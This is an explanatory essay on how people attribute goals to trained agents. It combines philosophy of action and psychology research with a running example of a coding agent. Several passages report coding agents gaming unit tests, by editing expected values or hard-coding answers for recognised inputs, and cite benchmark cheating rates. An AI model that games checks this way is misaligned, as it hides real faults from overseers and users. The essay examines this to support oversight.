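# At what level of description should humans attribute goals to trained agents?

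## One behaviour, many true descriptions

Goal attribution means explaining or predicting what something does by naming an outcome it pursues. People do this with one another all the time, and increasingly with trained agents, which are systems that learned how to choose actions through training instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Some are reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to play a game or steer a robot. Others are language agents, which are language models that act in steps through tools such as a browser or a code editor. An agent's overseer is whoever judges, approves or corrects what it does. An overseer can describe the same behaviour mechanically ("it moves right") or by a purpose ("it wants the coin"). Often both descriptions are true, but they can lead to different expectations about what the agent will do next.

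### A coding agent edits a test

Suppose a user tells a coding agent that an online shop's unit tests are failing and asks it to fix the bug. Each test is a short program that runs a piece of the shop's code and compares the result with an expected value. In one test, the expected delivery fee is 5, but the code returns 7. The agent changes the 5 to a 7 in the test file and reruns the tests, and they all pass.

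Anyone who reads the log will agree that the agent output some characters, changed a test and made the tests pass. Whether it also fixed the bug and helped the user depends on what the shop's fee is meant to be. If the shop raised its fee to 7 last month and nobody updated the test, the stale test was the bug, and all five descriptions are true. If the fee is still 5, the shop is overcharging its customers, and the agent has disabled the test that detected it.

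An overseer cannot tell these cases apart from the edit alone, because coding agents also edit tests for ordinary reasons. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied performance fixes by coding agents and found 216 accepted fixes that changed at least one test file. Its classification scheme includes a category for plain adaptation, such as updating a renamed symbol in six files of expected output. Knowing that the agent passed every test doesn't help much more. *TestJack* (2026) points out that fixed tests check only part of what a task requires, so an agent can pass them all and still miss required behaviour. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) cites studies in which many patches that had counted as correct behaved differently from the reference fix.

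The five descriptions also differ in what they imply about the next task. Take one in which a test contradicts the user's written request:

| Description | True of the edit when | What to expect on the next task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It outputs characters | Always | More characters, but no hint of which |
| It changes a test | Always | It edits the test again, if it has write access |
| It makes the tests pass | Always | It gets a pass by whatever route is open |
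| It fixes the bug | The test was wrong | It follows the request and leaves the test failing |
| It helps the user | The user needed the test corrected | It reports the contradiction, or asks |

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short algorithm puzzles) and SWE-bench (repairs to real projects with many files), so that no honest solution could pass. The "one-off" version changes a single expected value, and the "conflicting" version requires two incompatible results from the same code. The researchers told the agents to put the written specification first, so any pass counts as cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. For the same model, "it makes the tests pass" was the better forecast on SWE-bench, and "it does what the user asked"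 was the better forecast on LiveCodeBench. Newer models have since replaced those of 2025, so the rates are dated, though the method still works.

The wording of the request also mattered. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time under loose instructions, whether or not these included the phrase "pass all tests". Under instructions to stop and explain any flawed test, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) similarly reports that telling three open-weight models to construct original solutions sharply reduced shortcuts, with little loss of problem-solving ability. So a goal description that leaves out the conditions under which it holds is probably too simple, even when it fits every case the overseer has seen.

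The higher-level description doesn't always lead to better predictions either. Suppose the overseer makes the test files read-only. Someone who has described the behaviour as "it changes tests" will expect the cheating to stop, while someone who has described it as "it makes the tests pass" will expect the model to find another way. Zhong and colleagues found models that fit each prediction. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cheated mainly by editing tests, and read-only files worked particularly well against it. GPT-5 and o3 spread their cheating across four methods. One was writing code that recognises a test's input and returns the expected answer, which read-only test files don't prevent.

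### Doing one thing by doing another

A visitor moves a finger, presses a button, rings a doorbell and wakes a baby. The word "by" puts these in order. The visitor wakes the baby by ringing the bell, rings the bell by pressing the button, and presses the button by moving a finger. The order does not reverse, since nobody presses a button by ringing a bell. A description's place in such an order is its *level of description*. A low-level description is closer to how the agent acts, and a high-level one is closer to why the agent acts or with what effect. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called the way this order stretches the "accordion effect", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry. If ringing the bell caused the baby to wake, then the visitor woke the baby.

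A person can understand the same action under several true descriptions, which psychologists call *act identities*. *A Theory of Action Identification*, by Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner, gives the example of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which subjects gave another person what looked like dangerous electric shocks. The subjects' action could be described as obeying an experimenter, advancing psychology, helping someone to learn, flipping switches, or merely moving their fingers. Action identification theory tries to explain which identity a person settles on, and when.

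The coding agent's series branches. The agent changed the test by outputting characters, and it made the tests pass by changing the test. In an ordinary repair of the shop's code, it would have made the tests pass *by fixing the bug*. Here, if it fixed the bug at all, it did so by changing the test, and the same edit also made the tests pass. Two overseers can therefore both describe the behaviour at a high level and still disagree about which outcome was the means and which the end. For an agent that pursues passing tests, fixing bugs is an *instrumental goal*, one it pursues only because it serves a further goal, and the agent may drop it if there is an easier way to make the tests pass.

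The visitor woke the baby, but not intentionally. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason. The question does not apply if the person can answer "I did not know I was doing that". Her example is a man who moves his arm up and down, works a pump, fills a house's water supply and poisons the people inside. Each description after the first answers "Why?" about the one before it by giving the man's intention. Thompson (1998), in an encyclopedia article on the book, adds that a person planning the act goes through the same descriptions in reverse, from end to means. Knowing that one is doing something is not enough to make it intentional, though. Anscombe also considers a pumper who knows that the water is poisonous but says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. Poisoning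 the household is then no part of his reason for pumping.

Some redescriptions of an act do not change the level of description. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* retells Anscombe's example of a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's plank. "Sawing Smith's plank" describes the same act and adds a fact about who owns the plank. That fact may matter a great deal to Smith, but it does not make sawing his plank a further thing that the man does by sawing.

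The best-known case comes from a 1963 essay by Davidson, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). A man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one act with four descriptions. The man's wish to turn on the light explains the act when it is described as flipping the switch, but not when it is described as alerting the prowler. Davidson therefore ties reasons to descriptions. Something is a *primary reason* for an action A under a description d only if it consists of a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain property, together with a belief that A, under d, has that property.

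Other philosophers, including Alvin Goldman, count several acts where Davidson counts one. The pumper moved his arm before he poisoned anybody, so if the two were the same act, he would have moved his arm before he moved his arm. Defenders of the single act reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that this way of counting produces too many acts, since pumping, pumping at noon and pumping while smiling become three. An overseer doesn't need to settle this dispute. Both camps accept that all the descriptions are true, and this is the source of the overseer's difficulty.

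Another problem from the same literature applies more directly to machines. Several reasons may each make sense of an act even though the person acted on only one of them. Davidson says the real reason is the one that caused the act. Some of his opponents use counterfactuals instead. For example, Mary eats asparagus, which is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it without the taste but not without the health benefit, she ate it for her health. *ImpossibleBench* in effect applies this counterfactual test to coding agents. It separates passing the tests from doing what the user asked, and records which of the two the agent follows.

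### How training produces an agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a computer terminal. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps its observations to its actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes the action at time t as a_t = π(z_t), where π is the policy and z_t is the agent's internal state, updated with every observation. Training adjusts π so that the total reward over an episode, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, is larger on average. The factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In most current systems π is a neural network, and training changes its numerical weights so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

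To build a language agent, developers first train a network to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) follows a common route from there, with further training on worked examples of tool use and coding, then reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also covers a simpler route, in which developers get a model to use tools through its prompt alone.

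The reward in the last stage can come from a second model trained to imitate human preferences, or from an automatic check. *Agent-RLVR* (2025), a paper on training software agents, describes both. For code, the check is often a set of unit tests. Suppose the shop's coding agent was trained this way, over many thousands of episodes in which it earned a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing them.

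Textbooks tend to call the reward the agent's goal. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) a reward signal "defines the goal of the agent", and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls maximising total reward the agent's "ultimate goal". This is a reasonable way to state the problem the designer has set, but as a description of the trained agent it is a hypothesis that may be false. Reward changes the policy during training, but the policy usually runs without reward afterwards.

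### Three things people call "the goal"

The *training objective* is the reward or loss developers used to train the agent. For the coding agent, it is passing the tests. Developers choose this objective and can look it up, but it can still differ from what they wanted. *TritonRL* (2025) mentions models that were supposed to write custom kernels (low-level routines for graphics chips) but passed the unit tests by calling ready-made library modules.

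The *behavioural goal* is the outcome whose pursuit best predicts what the agent does, including in situations unlike its training. Suppose every test in training agreed with the written request. An agent that pursues passing tests and one that pursues fulfilling the request would then have earned the same rewards, so nobody could use the training record to tell which goal an agent had. Passing tests would be a *proxy*, an outcome that coincided with the intended one in training but may not later. Naming a behavioural goal means taking what philosophers call the intentional stance, which is predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This doesn't specify what happens inside the system.

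A *represented goal* is an internal state that stands for an outcome and steers the agent's actions towards it. An agent could have a behavioural goal without having a represented one. For example, a coding agent could be a large bundle of habits: when the log shows a failure, open the file listed there; when the expected value differs from the actual one, overwrite it. Nothing in this agent would stand for passing the tests, yet "it is trying to pass the tests" would predict its behaviour well. Hommel (2003), in *Planning and representing intentional action*, raises the same possibility about people in laboratory tasks. Someone who learned the right associations fast enough would be indistinguishable from a true planner without ever anticipating the intended effect. Hommel then argues from several lines of evidence that planning does play an important role in human action, but we can't extend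 that conclusion to a trained agent without separate evidence.

The two hypotheses should predict different behaviour in situations the agent's habits don't cover, such as a test system whose logs look like nothing in its training. An agent with a represented goal should search for a new way to get a pass, while one with only habits should stall or do something irrelevant. An agent with a very large stock of habits could go a long time before meeting such a situation. The opposite mismatch is also possible, since an agent might represent fixing the bug but be so clumsy at it that some other outcome predicts its behaviour better.

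### Level, length and Marr's levels

A high-level description can be long or short. "It wanted the tests to pass" is as brief as "it changed line 12", but an explanation by goals can run for pages once it includes the agent's beliefs and plans. Length depends mostly on what the listener is asking. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of social science research, finds that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and expect one or two causes selected from many. A one-line answer to why the agent changed the test instead of the shop's code will probably mention a goal, while a one-line answer to why it wrote 7 instead of 8 is that the code returned 7.

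Levels of description also differ from the levels of analysis in the neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982), though the two are easy to confuse. Marr distinguished what a system computes, and why, from the procedure it uses and the hardware that runs the procedure. A pocket calculator, for example, computes sums by adding digit by digit and carrying where necessary, and its circuits carry out those steps. Marr's levels sort questions about a system, whereas levels of description sort descriptions of an act. "It changed a test" and "it made the tests pass" are at different levels of description, but both describe outward behaviour rather than a procedure or hardware.

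The schemes overlap in one respect, since a behavioural goal resembles an answer to Marr's question about what the system computes. A represented goal belongs in the description of the procedure, because attributing one means claiming that a particular internal state helps produce the behaviour. An overseer who goes from "it changed a test" to "it made the tests pass" has described the behaviour at a higher level but has not yet learned anything about the procedure.

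### Which description, and for what purpose?

Which description an overseer should rely on depends on what the overseer has to decide. To approve or reject the edit to the shop's tests, "it changed a 5 to a 7 in this file" is a good place to start, because the overseer can then check the actual delivery fee, which no theory of the agent's goals will supply. To decide whether the same agent should work on the payment system, the overseer has to predict what it will do on tasks nobody has watched it do, and so needs a behavioural goal and the conditions under which it holds. A developer who wants to train the habit out of the agent needs to know what the training objective rewarded. It would also help to know whether the agent has a represented goal to change or only many habits.

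## How people choose a level for an action, and when they change it

Vallacher and Wegner's action identification theory began as an account of how people understand their own actions. Wegner and others later applied it to how people understand one another, but there is less evidence for this use.

### Three principles

*The Emergence of Action* (Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues, 1984) ranks act identities with the word "by", as in the example of the visitor and the doorbell. A host prepares for guests by cleaning the house, and cleans the house by washing the floors. The theory's three principles describe how people move up and down this ranking.

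According to the first principle, people carry out an action under one dominant identity, which they use to keep the action on course. A woman who is eating may know that she is chewing, overcoming boredom and gaining weight, but if someone asked what she was doing, she would probably mention only one of these. Under the theory, her answer helps predict what she will do next. If she says she is overcoming boredom, she may stop eating when the phone rings, whereas if she says she is gaining weight for a film role, she will probably come back and finish her food.

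The second principle is that when a higher and a lower identity are both available, people tend to adopt the higher one, because it gives them more information about what depends on the act. Wegner and colleagues give the example of someone who could see the same act as "throwing dice" or "winning a million dollars". Sticking to "throwing dice" would seem short-sighted.

The third principle, by contrast, is that a lower identity takes over when a person can't keep an action going under its dominant identity. An inexperienced cook making a meal may have to think about boiling water, or even about finding the kettle. Once the water is boiling, the cook can go back to thinking about the meal. People therefore move up until the action starts to fail, move down to repair it, and move up again. Over time they should settle at the highest level at which they can still carry out the action.

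### Context, difficulty and experience

Vallacher and Wegner's 1987 article *What Do People Think They're Doing?* names three influences on the level at which a person thinks of an action. One is context, which helps determine which high-level identities are available. For example, pushing a doorbell is delivering a parcel when a courier does it and trick-or-treating when a child does it on Halloween.

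Another factor is difficulty. In a 1983 experiment that the article describes, some participants ate Cheetos, a puffed corn snack, with their fingers, and others had to use chopsticks. The chopstick users were more inclined to describe the mechanics of eating and less inclined to describe purposes such as reducing hunger. This fits the third principle, but chopsticks also make the movements of eating more noticeable, which alone might lead people to mention them.

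Different parts of a task can make it difficult. In *What am I doing?*, Potts and Carlson (2022) had participants memorise sequences of letters and report them by moving a cursor to targets on a screen. Small targets made aiming harder, and sequences that kept changing made remembering harder. Both kinds of difficulty affected how participants identified the action and how much control they felt they had over it, though some results differed from those of earlier studies. Whether a harder task lowers the level at which people identify an action therefore probably depends on which part of the task is hard.

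The third influence is experience. Wegner and colleagues cite several studies in which novices thought about an action mainly in terms of its details. With practice, people can do the details automatically and think about something else. This complicates attempts to change a habit. Heavy smokers already have a familiar high-level identity for smoking, so anyone who tells them they are "killing themselves" is asking them to accept a new meaning before they have given up the old one. Wegner and colleagues suggest first making smokers attend to the details of the act, then offering the new meaning.

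### How an action acquires a new meaning

That suggestion rests on a prediction that follows from the three principles together. A person who has dropped to a low-level identity for an action will look for a higher-level one, which may differ from the one they started with. Wegner and colleagues call this *emergence*. Suppose a man is going to work and the front door sticks. For a moment he is only opening a door. As it gives way he feels a rush of air and realizes that he is letting in fresh air, so he opens a window as well.

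Wegner and colleagues found a real sequence of this kind in telephone interviews about getting married. A month before their wedding, people tended to say that they were expressing their love. The day before, they tended to say that they were hiring a photographer, getting a special outfit and saying vows. A month after the wedding, they were again more inclined to give a high-level description, but now it was "getting problems". Wegner and colleagues acknowledge that the interviews show only that descriptions differ between stages, and not whether the low-level stage caused the new meaning to emerge. The two experiments in *The Emergence of Action* were meant to test that.

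In the first experiment, 61 students listed either things they did as part of going to college, such as studying, or things they did as a result of it, such as preparing for a career. Each student then read an invented newspaper article about a study. In one version, the study found that college graduates have more sex than other people and enjoy it more, and in the other, that they have less and enjoy it less. Students who had listed things they did as part of going to college believed the article more than the other students did, whichever version they read, by an average of about two points on a scale from 3 to 21.

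The theory predicts this, but although the students who had listed details were less sceptical than the others, on the whole they still didn't believe the article. All four groups had averages between 8.3 and 11.9, below the scale's midpoint of 12. Wegner and colleagues also mention a rival explanation, that students who had just listed high-level purposes may have felt committed to them and so resisted a new one.

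Their second experiment did not use the lists. Forty students who drank coffee every day came to the laboratory for what they thought was a study of its physiological effects. Some drank from a normal cup, and others from a cup on top of a tin can full of rocks, which stood about 20 cm high and weighed half a kilogram. All the coffee was decaffeinated. The students filled in a questionnaire whose questions suggested either that coffee makes people seek stimulation or that it makes them avoid it. They then listened to music through headphones and adjusted the volume, while the experimenter secretly recorded their settings.

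On a scale from 1 to 7, students with the heavy cup chose an average volume of 5.47 if the questionnaire had been about seeking stimulation and 4.03 if it had been about avoiding it. They had apparently accepted the suggested meaning of drinking coffee and then acted on it. Students with the normal cup chose 4.22 and 5.20, the opposite of what the questionnaires suggested. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but it contributes to the interaction between cup and questionnaire, which is part of the evidence for the result. The theory doesn't explain why people with normal cups would do the reverse of what they read. With only 8 to 13 students in each group, the reversal may well be due to chance, which could also have enlarged the difference among students with heavy cups.

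The researchers did not ask these students how they identified drinking coffee, because they worried that answering would commit the students to an identity. Instead they tested the cups on 32 other students. Low-level identities such as "swallowing" accounted for 55% of the ratings from students with the heavy cup and 43% from students with the normal cup. This is reasonable evidence that the heavy cup lowers the level, but there is weaker evidence that the lower level made the first group open to suggestion.

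### The Behavior Identification Form

People also differ in the level they generally prefer. To measure this, Vallacher and Wegner published the *Behavior Identification Form* in 1989. It lists 25 everyday actions with two descriptions of each, and respondents choose the one that they think fits better. The score is the number of high-level choices. Five of the items are:

| Action | Low-level description | High-level description |
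| --- | --- | --- |
| Locking a door | Putting a key in the lock | Securing the house |
| Pushing a doorbell | Moving a finger | Seeing if someone's home |
| Brushing teeth | Moving a brush around in one's mouth | Preventing tooth decay |
| Voting | Marking a ballot | Influencing the election |
| Paying the rent | Writing a check | Maintaining a place to live |

Scores on the form do change when people change how they think. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports that directly asking people to imagine events in abstract or concrete terms changed their scores by 1.42 standard deviations, a very large effect. Four other measures of abstract thinking failed the same kind of test.

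It has two weaknesses that matter here. The first is that the high-level options tend to sound nicer. When Calderon and colleagues asked 302 people to compare the two descriptions of each action, the participants rated the high-level ones 0.75 standard deviations more positive. A respondent who wants to describe someone kindly will therefore score as a high-level thinker.

The other weakness is that respondents choose between two descriptions that somebody else wrote, and both are normally acceptable. The form can't show which description they would have produced unaided, or how often people go wrong when they move up a level. In the example of the shop's delivery fee, "it fixed the bug" might be false, and none of the 25 items presents that risk.

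### Describing what somebody else is doing

Describing a person at a door as "securing the house" implies that they want the house to be secure, while "putting a key in the lock" implies much less about what they want. An observer who prefers high-level descriptions might therefore also attribute more of a mind to the person. Kozak, Marsh and Wegner tested this idea in *What Do I Think You're Doing?* (2006).

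In Study 1, participants chose between low-level and high-level descriptions of a target person's actions and rated the target's capacity for emotion, intention and cognition. Among the 50 participants included in the analysis, high-level choices correlated with attributed intention at .32 and with attributed cognition at .44, but with attributed emotion at only .04. We would expect this if describing an act by its purpose mainly involves seeing the actor as someone who thinks and plans.

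Fifty people are too few to establish that pattern. In a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of .32 runs from about .05 to .55, and the one around .04 runs from about −.24 to .31, so the true correlations with intention and emotion could be the same. The open-science organisation FORRT keeps an atlas of replications, which lists one attempt to repeat the work in *What Do I Think You're Doing?*, by Hin and Feldman in 2021. They found a correlation of .08 between high-level descriptions and overall mind attribution, compared with .30 in the original. Their confidence interval, from −.07 to .24, is consistent with a weak relationship but not with one as strong as the original estimate. FORRT classes the outcome as mixed.

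Kozak and colleagues' other studies varied the target or the participants' point of view. Participants chose higher-level descriptions for people they liked than for people they disliked, and attributed more mind to the people they liked. Both measures were lower for a target who was suffering a misfortune. In a further study, participants described liked people's good actions at a higher level than their bad ones, and did the reverse for disliked people. Liking someone therefore seems to raise the level for actions that fit the observer's opinion of the person, rather than for all actions.

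In the last study, the researchers told some participants to adopt the target's perspective. This led to higher-level descriptions but had no effect on mind attribution. Of all the studies, this one probably gives the best evidence about cause and effect, because the instruction changed the level of description without changing how much participants liked the target. If describing an act by its purpose were enough to make people see more of a mind behind it, mind attribution should have risen too. Liking may affect both measures separately, or the instruction may have been too weak to produce a visible change in mind attribution.

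These findings are limited further because the targets are imagined, and an imagined person never does anything to contradict the participant's description. The studies can show which descriptions go with which attitudes, but not whether someone who chose "securing the house" would predict the target's next action better than someone who chose "putting a key in the lock". They also can't show how an observer's description changes over a long action with pauses and mistakes. Experiments in which people watch machines come closer to the overseer's position, but they also leave open what a preference for high-level words measures.

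### Does distance raise the level?

*Construal level theory* suggests that Kozak and colleagues' result for liking should have gone the other way. The theory, developed by Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant from them. Things can be distant in time, in space, socially, or because they are unlikely. A year before a friend's wedding, a guest may think about celebrating the couple's love. The day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get to the ceremony.

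The wedding interviews in *The Emergence of Action* fit construal level theory as well as they fit action identification theory. Respondents may have thought about photographers and outfits because they needed attention, or because the wedding was the next day. But the theories' supporters report results about other people's actions that are hard to reconcile. Kozak and colleagues found that people describe the actions of those they like at a higher level than the actions of those they dislike. Liked people are presumably closer to us, and construal level theory predicts higher-level descriptions for people who are distant or unlike us.

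The evidence for construal level theory looks much weaker than it once did. In a 1998 study by Liberman and Trope, 32 people filled in a shortened Behavior Identification Form while imagining doing the actions either tomorrow or next year. Those who imagined next year chose more high-level descriptions, by 0.92 standard deviations. In 2006, Fujita and colleagues asked 68 students in New York to imagine moving to an apartment either about 3 miles or over 3,000 miles away. Those who imagined the longer move chose more high-level descriptions, by 0.55 standard deviations. A 2015 meta-analysis by Soderberg and colleagues reported a medium-sized effect across the literature. But when Maier and colleagues reanalysed its data in 2024 and corrected for publication bias, the estimated effect was close to zero.

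Calderon and colleagues then organised a much larger test. Laboratories in 27 countries and regions collected data from 11,775 people, who each took part in one of four experiments with the Behavior Identification Form. Two of the experiments repeated the studies of time and space. The other two used new designs because the team could find no suitable studies to repeat. In the table, a positive number means people chose more high-level descriptions in the distant condition. The unit is again the standard deviation.

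| Kind of distance | Close or distant condition | Original result | New result (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | New home just outside one's own city or a faraway one | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social | A person similar or dissimilar to oneself | None | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | A 95% or 5% chance that a friend will move | None | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

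Only time had an effect in the predicted direction, and it was tiny. On average, people who imagined next year chose about 0.3 more high-level descriptions out of 19. A study would need 4,927 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, but the typical earlier study had 70. If the true effects are this small, most of the earlier studies had almost no chance of detecting them, which makes their positive results hard to trust.

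The social experiment is the most relevant to how people describe one another. A 24-year-old British woman, for example, imagined either Hannah, who was 26 and shared several of her interests, or Paul, who was 44 and shared none of them. Participants chose more high-level descriptions for the similar person, which contradicts construal level theory and agrees with Kozak and colleagues' result for liking. But the effect fell to 0.006 standard deviations once Calderon and colleagues accounted for how positive each description sounded. Participants had chosen more positive descriptions for the similar person, and these happened to be the higher-level ones.

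That could also explain some of Kozak and colleagues' results, to the extent that their high-level descriptions were more flattering. A participant who likes someone may prefer "preventing tooth decay" to "moving a brush around in one's mouth" simply because it sounds better. The researchers had noticed that positivity matters, as their finding about good and bad actions shows, but that finding doesn't separate a preference for flattering descriptions from a preference for high-level ones.

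*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a published commentary defending construal level theory, objects that many of the replication's participants were inattentive, that some were not native speakers of the study's language, and that some translations changed the meaning of the materials. It also calls the manipulations of distance confusing, weak or confounded with positivity. It reports a reanalysis of some of the data and a new replication, both of which showed an effect of distance in time.

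Inattention was a real problem, since about 17% of participants failed a question about the instructions they had just read, but excluding them barely changed the estimates. The effect for time stayed at 0.08, although its confidence interval now included zero. Calderon and colleagues also asked people who had taken part in one of the other three experiments to rate the conditions, and these people rated the distant conditions as much more distant than the close ones. One objection in the commentary is that these checks did not test the actual manipulations. The ratings do show that "next year" feels further away than "tomorrow", but not how strongly the people who filled in the form felt that difference.

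A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises problems of design and measurement, and argues against judging a whole theory by one replication. That is fair, since construal level theory makes many predictions that the form does not measure. But a broader test, *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), was also unfavorable. Presented at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS), it repeated 20 published studies with a total of 6,513 participants. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average correlation was below .10.

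Distance in time may have a small effect on the level people choose. The evidence for other kinds of distance is poor, so it would be unwise to predict from this literature that overseers will describe an agent at a higher level because it seems remote or unlike them, or because they like it. There is better evidence that people prefer favorable descriptions, which could matter in practice because "it helped the customer" sounds better than "it made the tests pass".

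### What an observer doesn't feel

The replications of construal level theory have little bearing on the core of action identification theory, because they vary how distant an action seems, not how hard it is to do. The experiments with chopsticks and heavy cups have small-sample problems too, but the idea behind them is plausible. If the cup is heavy enough, a person who thinks of drinking as "waking myself up" will spill the coffee unless they pay some attention to their hand, so the difficulty of the action leads them to describe it at a lower, more useful level.

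A drinker who spills may have to think of her action differently to keep drinking, but someone watching from the next table doesn't. The observer can go on thinking "she is waking herself up" whether the cup is light or heavy, and whether the drinker is thinking about caffeine or about not spilling. Even an observer who notices that something went wrong can keep the same description.

How people describe their own actions also influences what they do next. The man at the sticking door opens a window because he has come to see himself as letting in fresh air. If a neighbour sees the open door and draws the same conclusion, that doesn't lead the man to open a window. So the first principle, that an actor's dominant identity is a guide to the actor's next move, can't simply be applied to an observer's description of someone else.

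An overseer who describes the shop's coding agent as "fixing bugs" is in the same position as the neighbour. The description won't make the agent fix bugs. If the agent has been changing the tests instead, it can continue without difficulty, and each passing test will look like another fixed bug. The overseer could discover the mistake by predicting what the agent will do when a test contradicts the written request, and then checking. The overseer has to do this deliberately, whereas the coffee drinker gets the equivalent information from the weight of the cup without looking for it.

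## What observers say machines are trying to do

Observers have to infer what an agent is trying to do from its behavior, and they readily do this even for things that obviously have no goals. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel asked people to describe an animation of geometric shapes moving around a screen. All but one described a human drama in which the shapes had intentions, motives and feelings, as Waytz (2013) recounts in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*. Heider later wrote that the film was "a chaos of juxtaposed items" if people saw only movements, and that motives gave it a structure. But motives that make sense of a film someone has already watched may not help predict what the shapes would do in the next one.

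### Working backwards from movement

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed a mathematical account of how people get from movements to goals. Planning starts with a goal and works out which actions would reach it cheaply. Inverse planning starts with the actions and asks which goal would have made them likely. The observer assumes that the agent is roughly rational, so that it usually takes an efficient route but sometimes strays. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

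P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand. The term before it is how likely an agent with that goal is to act this way. The symbol ∝ means the observer still has to rescale the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose an agent starts at the left of a grid, with a coin in the upper right corner and an exit in the lower right. The observer at first considers the two goals equally likely. At each step, an agent whose goal is the coin moves up and right with probability 0.6, straight right with probability 0.2, and down and right with probability 0.15. It moves in each of the other five directions with probability 0.01. For an agent whose goal is the exit, the 0.6 and the 0.15 are swapped. The table shows how the observer's belief changes over four steps.

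| The agent moves | Probability that it wants the coin, if goals never change | Same, if goals can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 50% | 50% |
| Up and right | 80% | 80% |
| Up and right | 94% | 88% |
| Down and right | 80% | 36% |

The first step is equally likely under both goals, so the observer learns nothing from it. The second is four times as likely if the agent wants the coin, which makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of the coin. In the middle column, the third step raises the odds to 16 to 1, and the last only brings them back to 4 to 1. In the right-hand column, the observer allows a 25% chance before each step that the agent has switched to the other goal. Older evidence therefore counts for less, and a single step towards the exit makes the exit the better guess.

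After the third step, an observer who thinks goals never change can use the same beliefs to forecast the next move, and should give another move up and right a probability of about 57% (0.94 × 0.6 + 0.06 × 0.15).

Baker and colleagues tested several versions of the model on 16 people, who watched a dot move through simple mazes and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three marked goals. Predictions from the version with changing goals correlated with the average ratings at .97, and those from the version with one fixed goal at .82. But a much cruder rule, that the goal is probably whatever the dot last moved towards, reached .96. This rule and the changing-goal version differed mainly where the dot's latest moves fitted two goals equally well. If the dot had earlier gone around a wall instead of taking a shortcut through a gap, participants thought it less likely to want the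 goal that the shortcut led to. The crude rule leaves out such earlier moves. In a second experiment, 16 people judged earlier points on a path after seeing all of it, and the correlations were .95 and .91.

So people seem to take account of routes an agent could have taken but didn't. However, the researchers had told them that the dots were intelligent aliens moving towards goals, and asked only which goal each one had, so nobody had to decide whether there was a goal at all. Suppose the agent on the grid moves left, away from both the coin and the exit. That move has a probability of 0.01 under either goal, so an observer who considers only those two goals stays at 50% for each. If the observer had also considered a third possibility, equally likely at the start, that the agent picks one of eight directions at random, they would now be 86% sure that it was moving at random. Inverse planning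 can therefore lead observers to reject goals as an explanation only if they have considered an alternative.

### Watching agents learn

Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, let people describe learning agents in their own words. They first interviewed nine people, five of whom had some experience of reinforcement learning. The participants watched an agent learn to cross a frozen lake, laid out as a grid, without falling into holes. The interviewers asked what was going on in "the brain of the agent" and why the agent acted as it did.

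The interviews produced 264 statements. Of these, 23 were about the agent's goals, 36 about its knowledge, 50 about its decisions and 18 about how it learned. The rest included remarks about its surroundings, behaviour and feelings. Only about 9% of the statements were about goals, even though the question about the agent's brain encouraged people to treat it as a thinking thing.

Some of the goals observers named were wrong, or at least unsupported. One was to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward did not include safety. An agent that falls into a hole doesn't reach the exit, so learning to reach the exit also means learning to avoid holes, which looks like caution to an observer. To test whether the agent also pursues safety for its own sake, the researchers could offer a longer route that stays further from the holes but gives no better chance of reaching the exit.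 An agent that pursues safety for its own sake should take the longer route, while one that pursues only the exit has no reason to.

The second study had 34 participants and used agents meant to seem less human. One was a cleaning robot that had to collect dirt and find the exit of a room without breaking vases. The other was a robot arm that had to push a box of medication across a table to a target. Participants watched three clips of each, from early, middle and late in its training, and after every clip they answered questions about the robot's goals, knowledge, decisions and learning. This gave 816 responses. In 276 statements, participants named an outcome as the goal, such as cleaning up the dirt or getting the box to the target. Another 55 statements were about doing the task well, for example quickly, and 13 were about exploring the surroundings. Participants said that the robot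 had no goal in only 4 statements.

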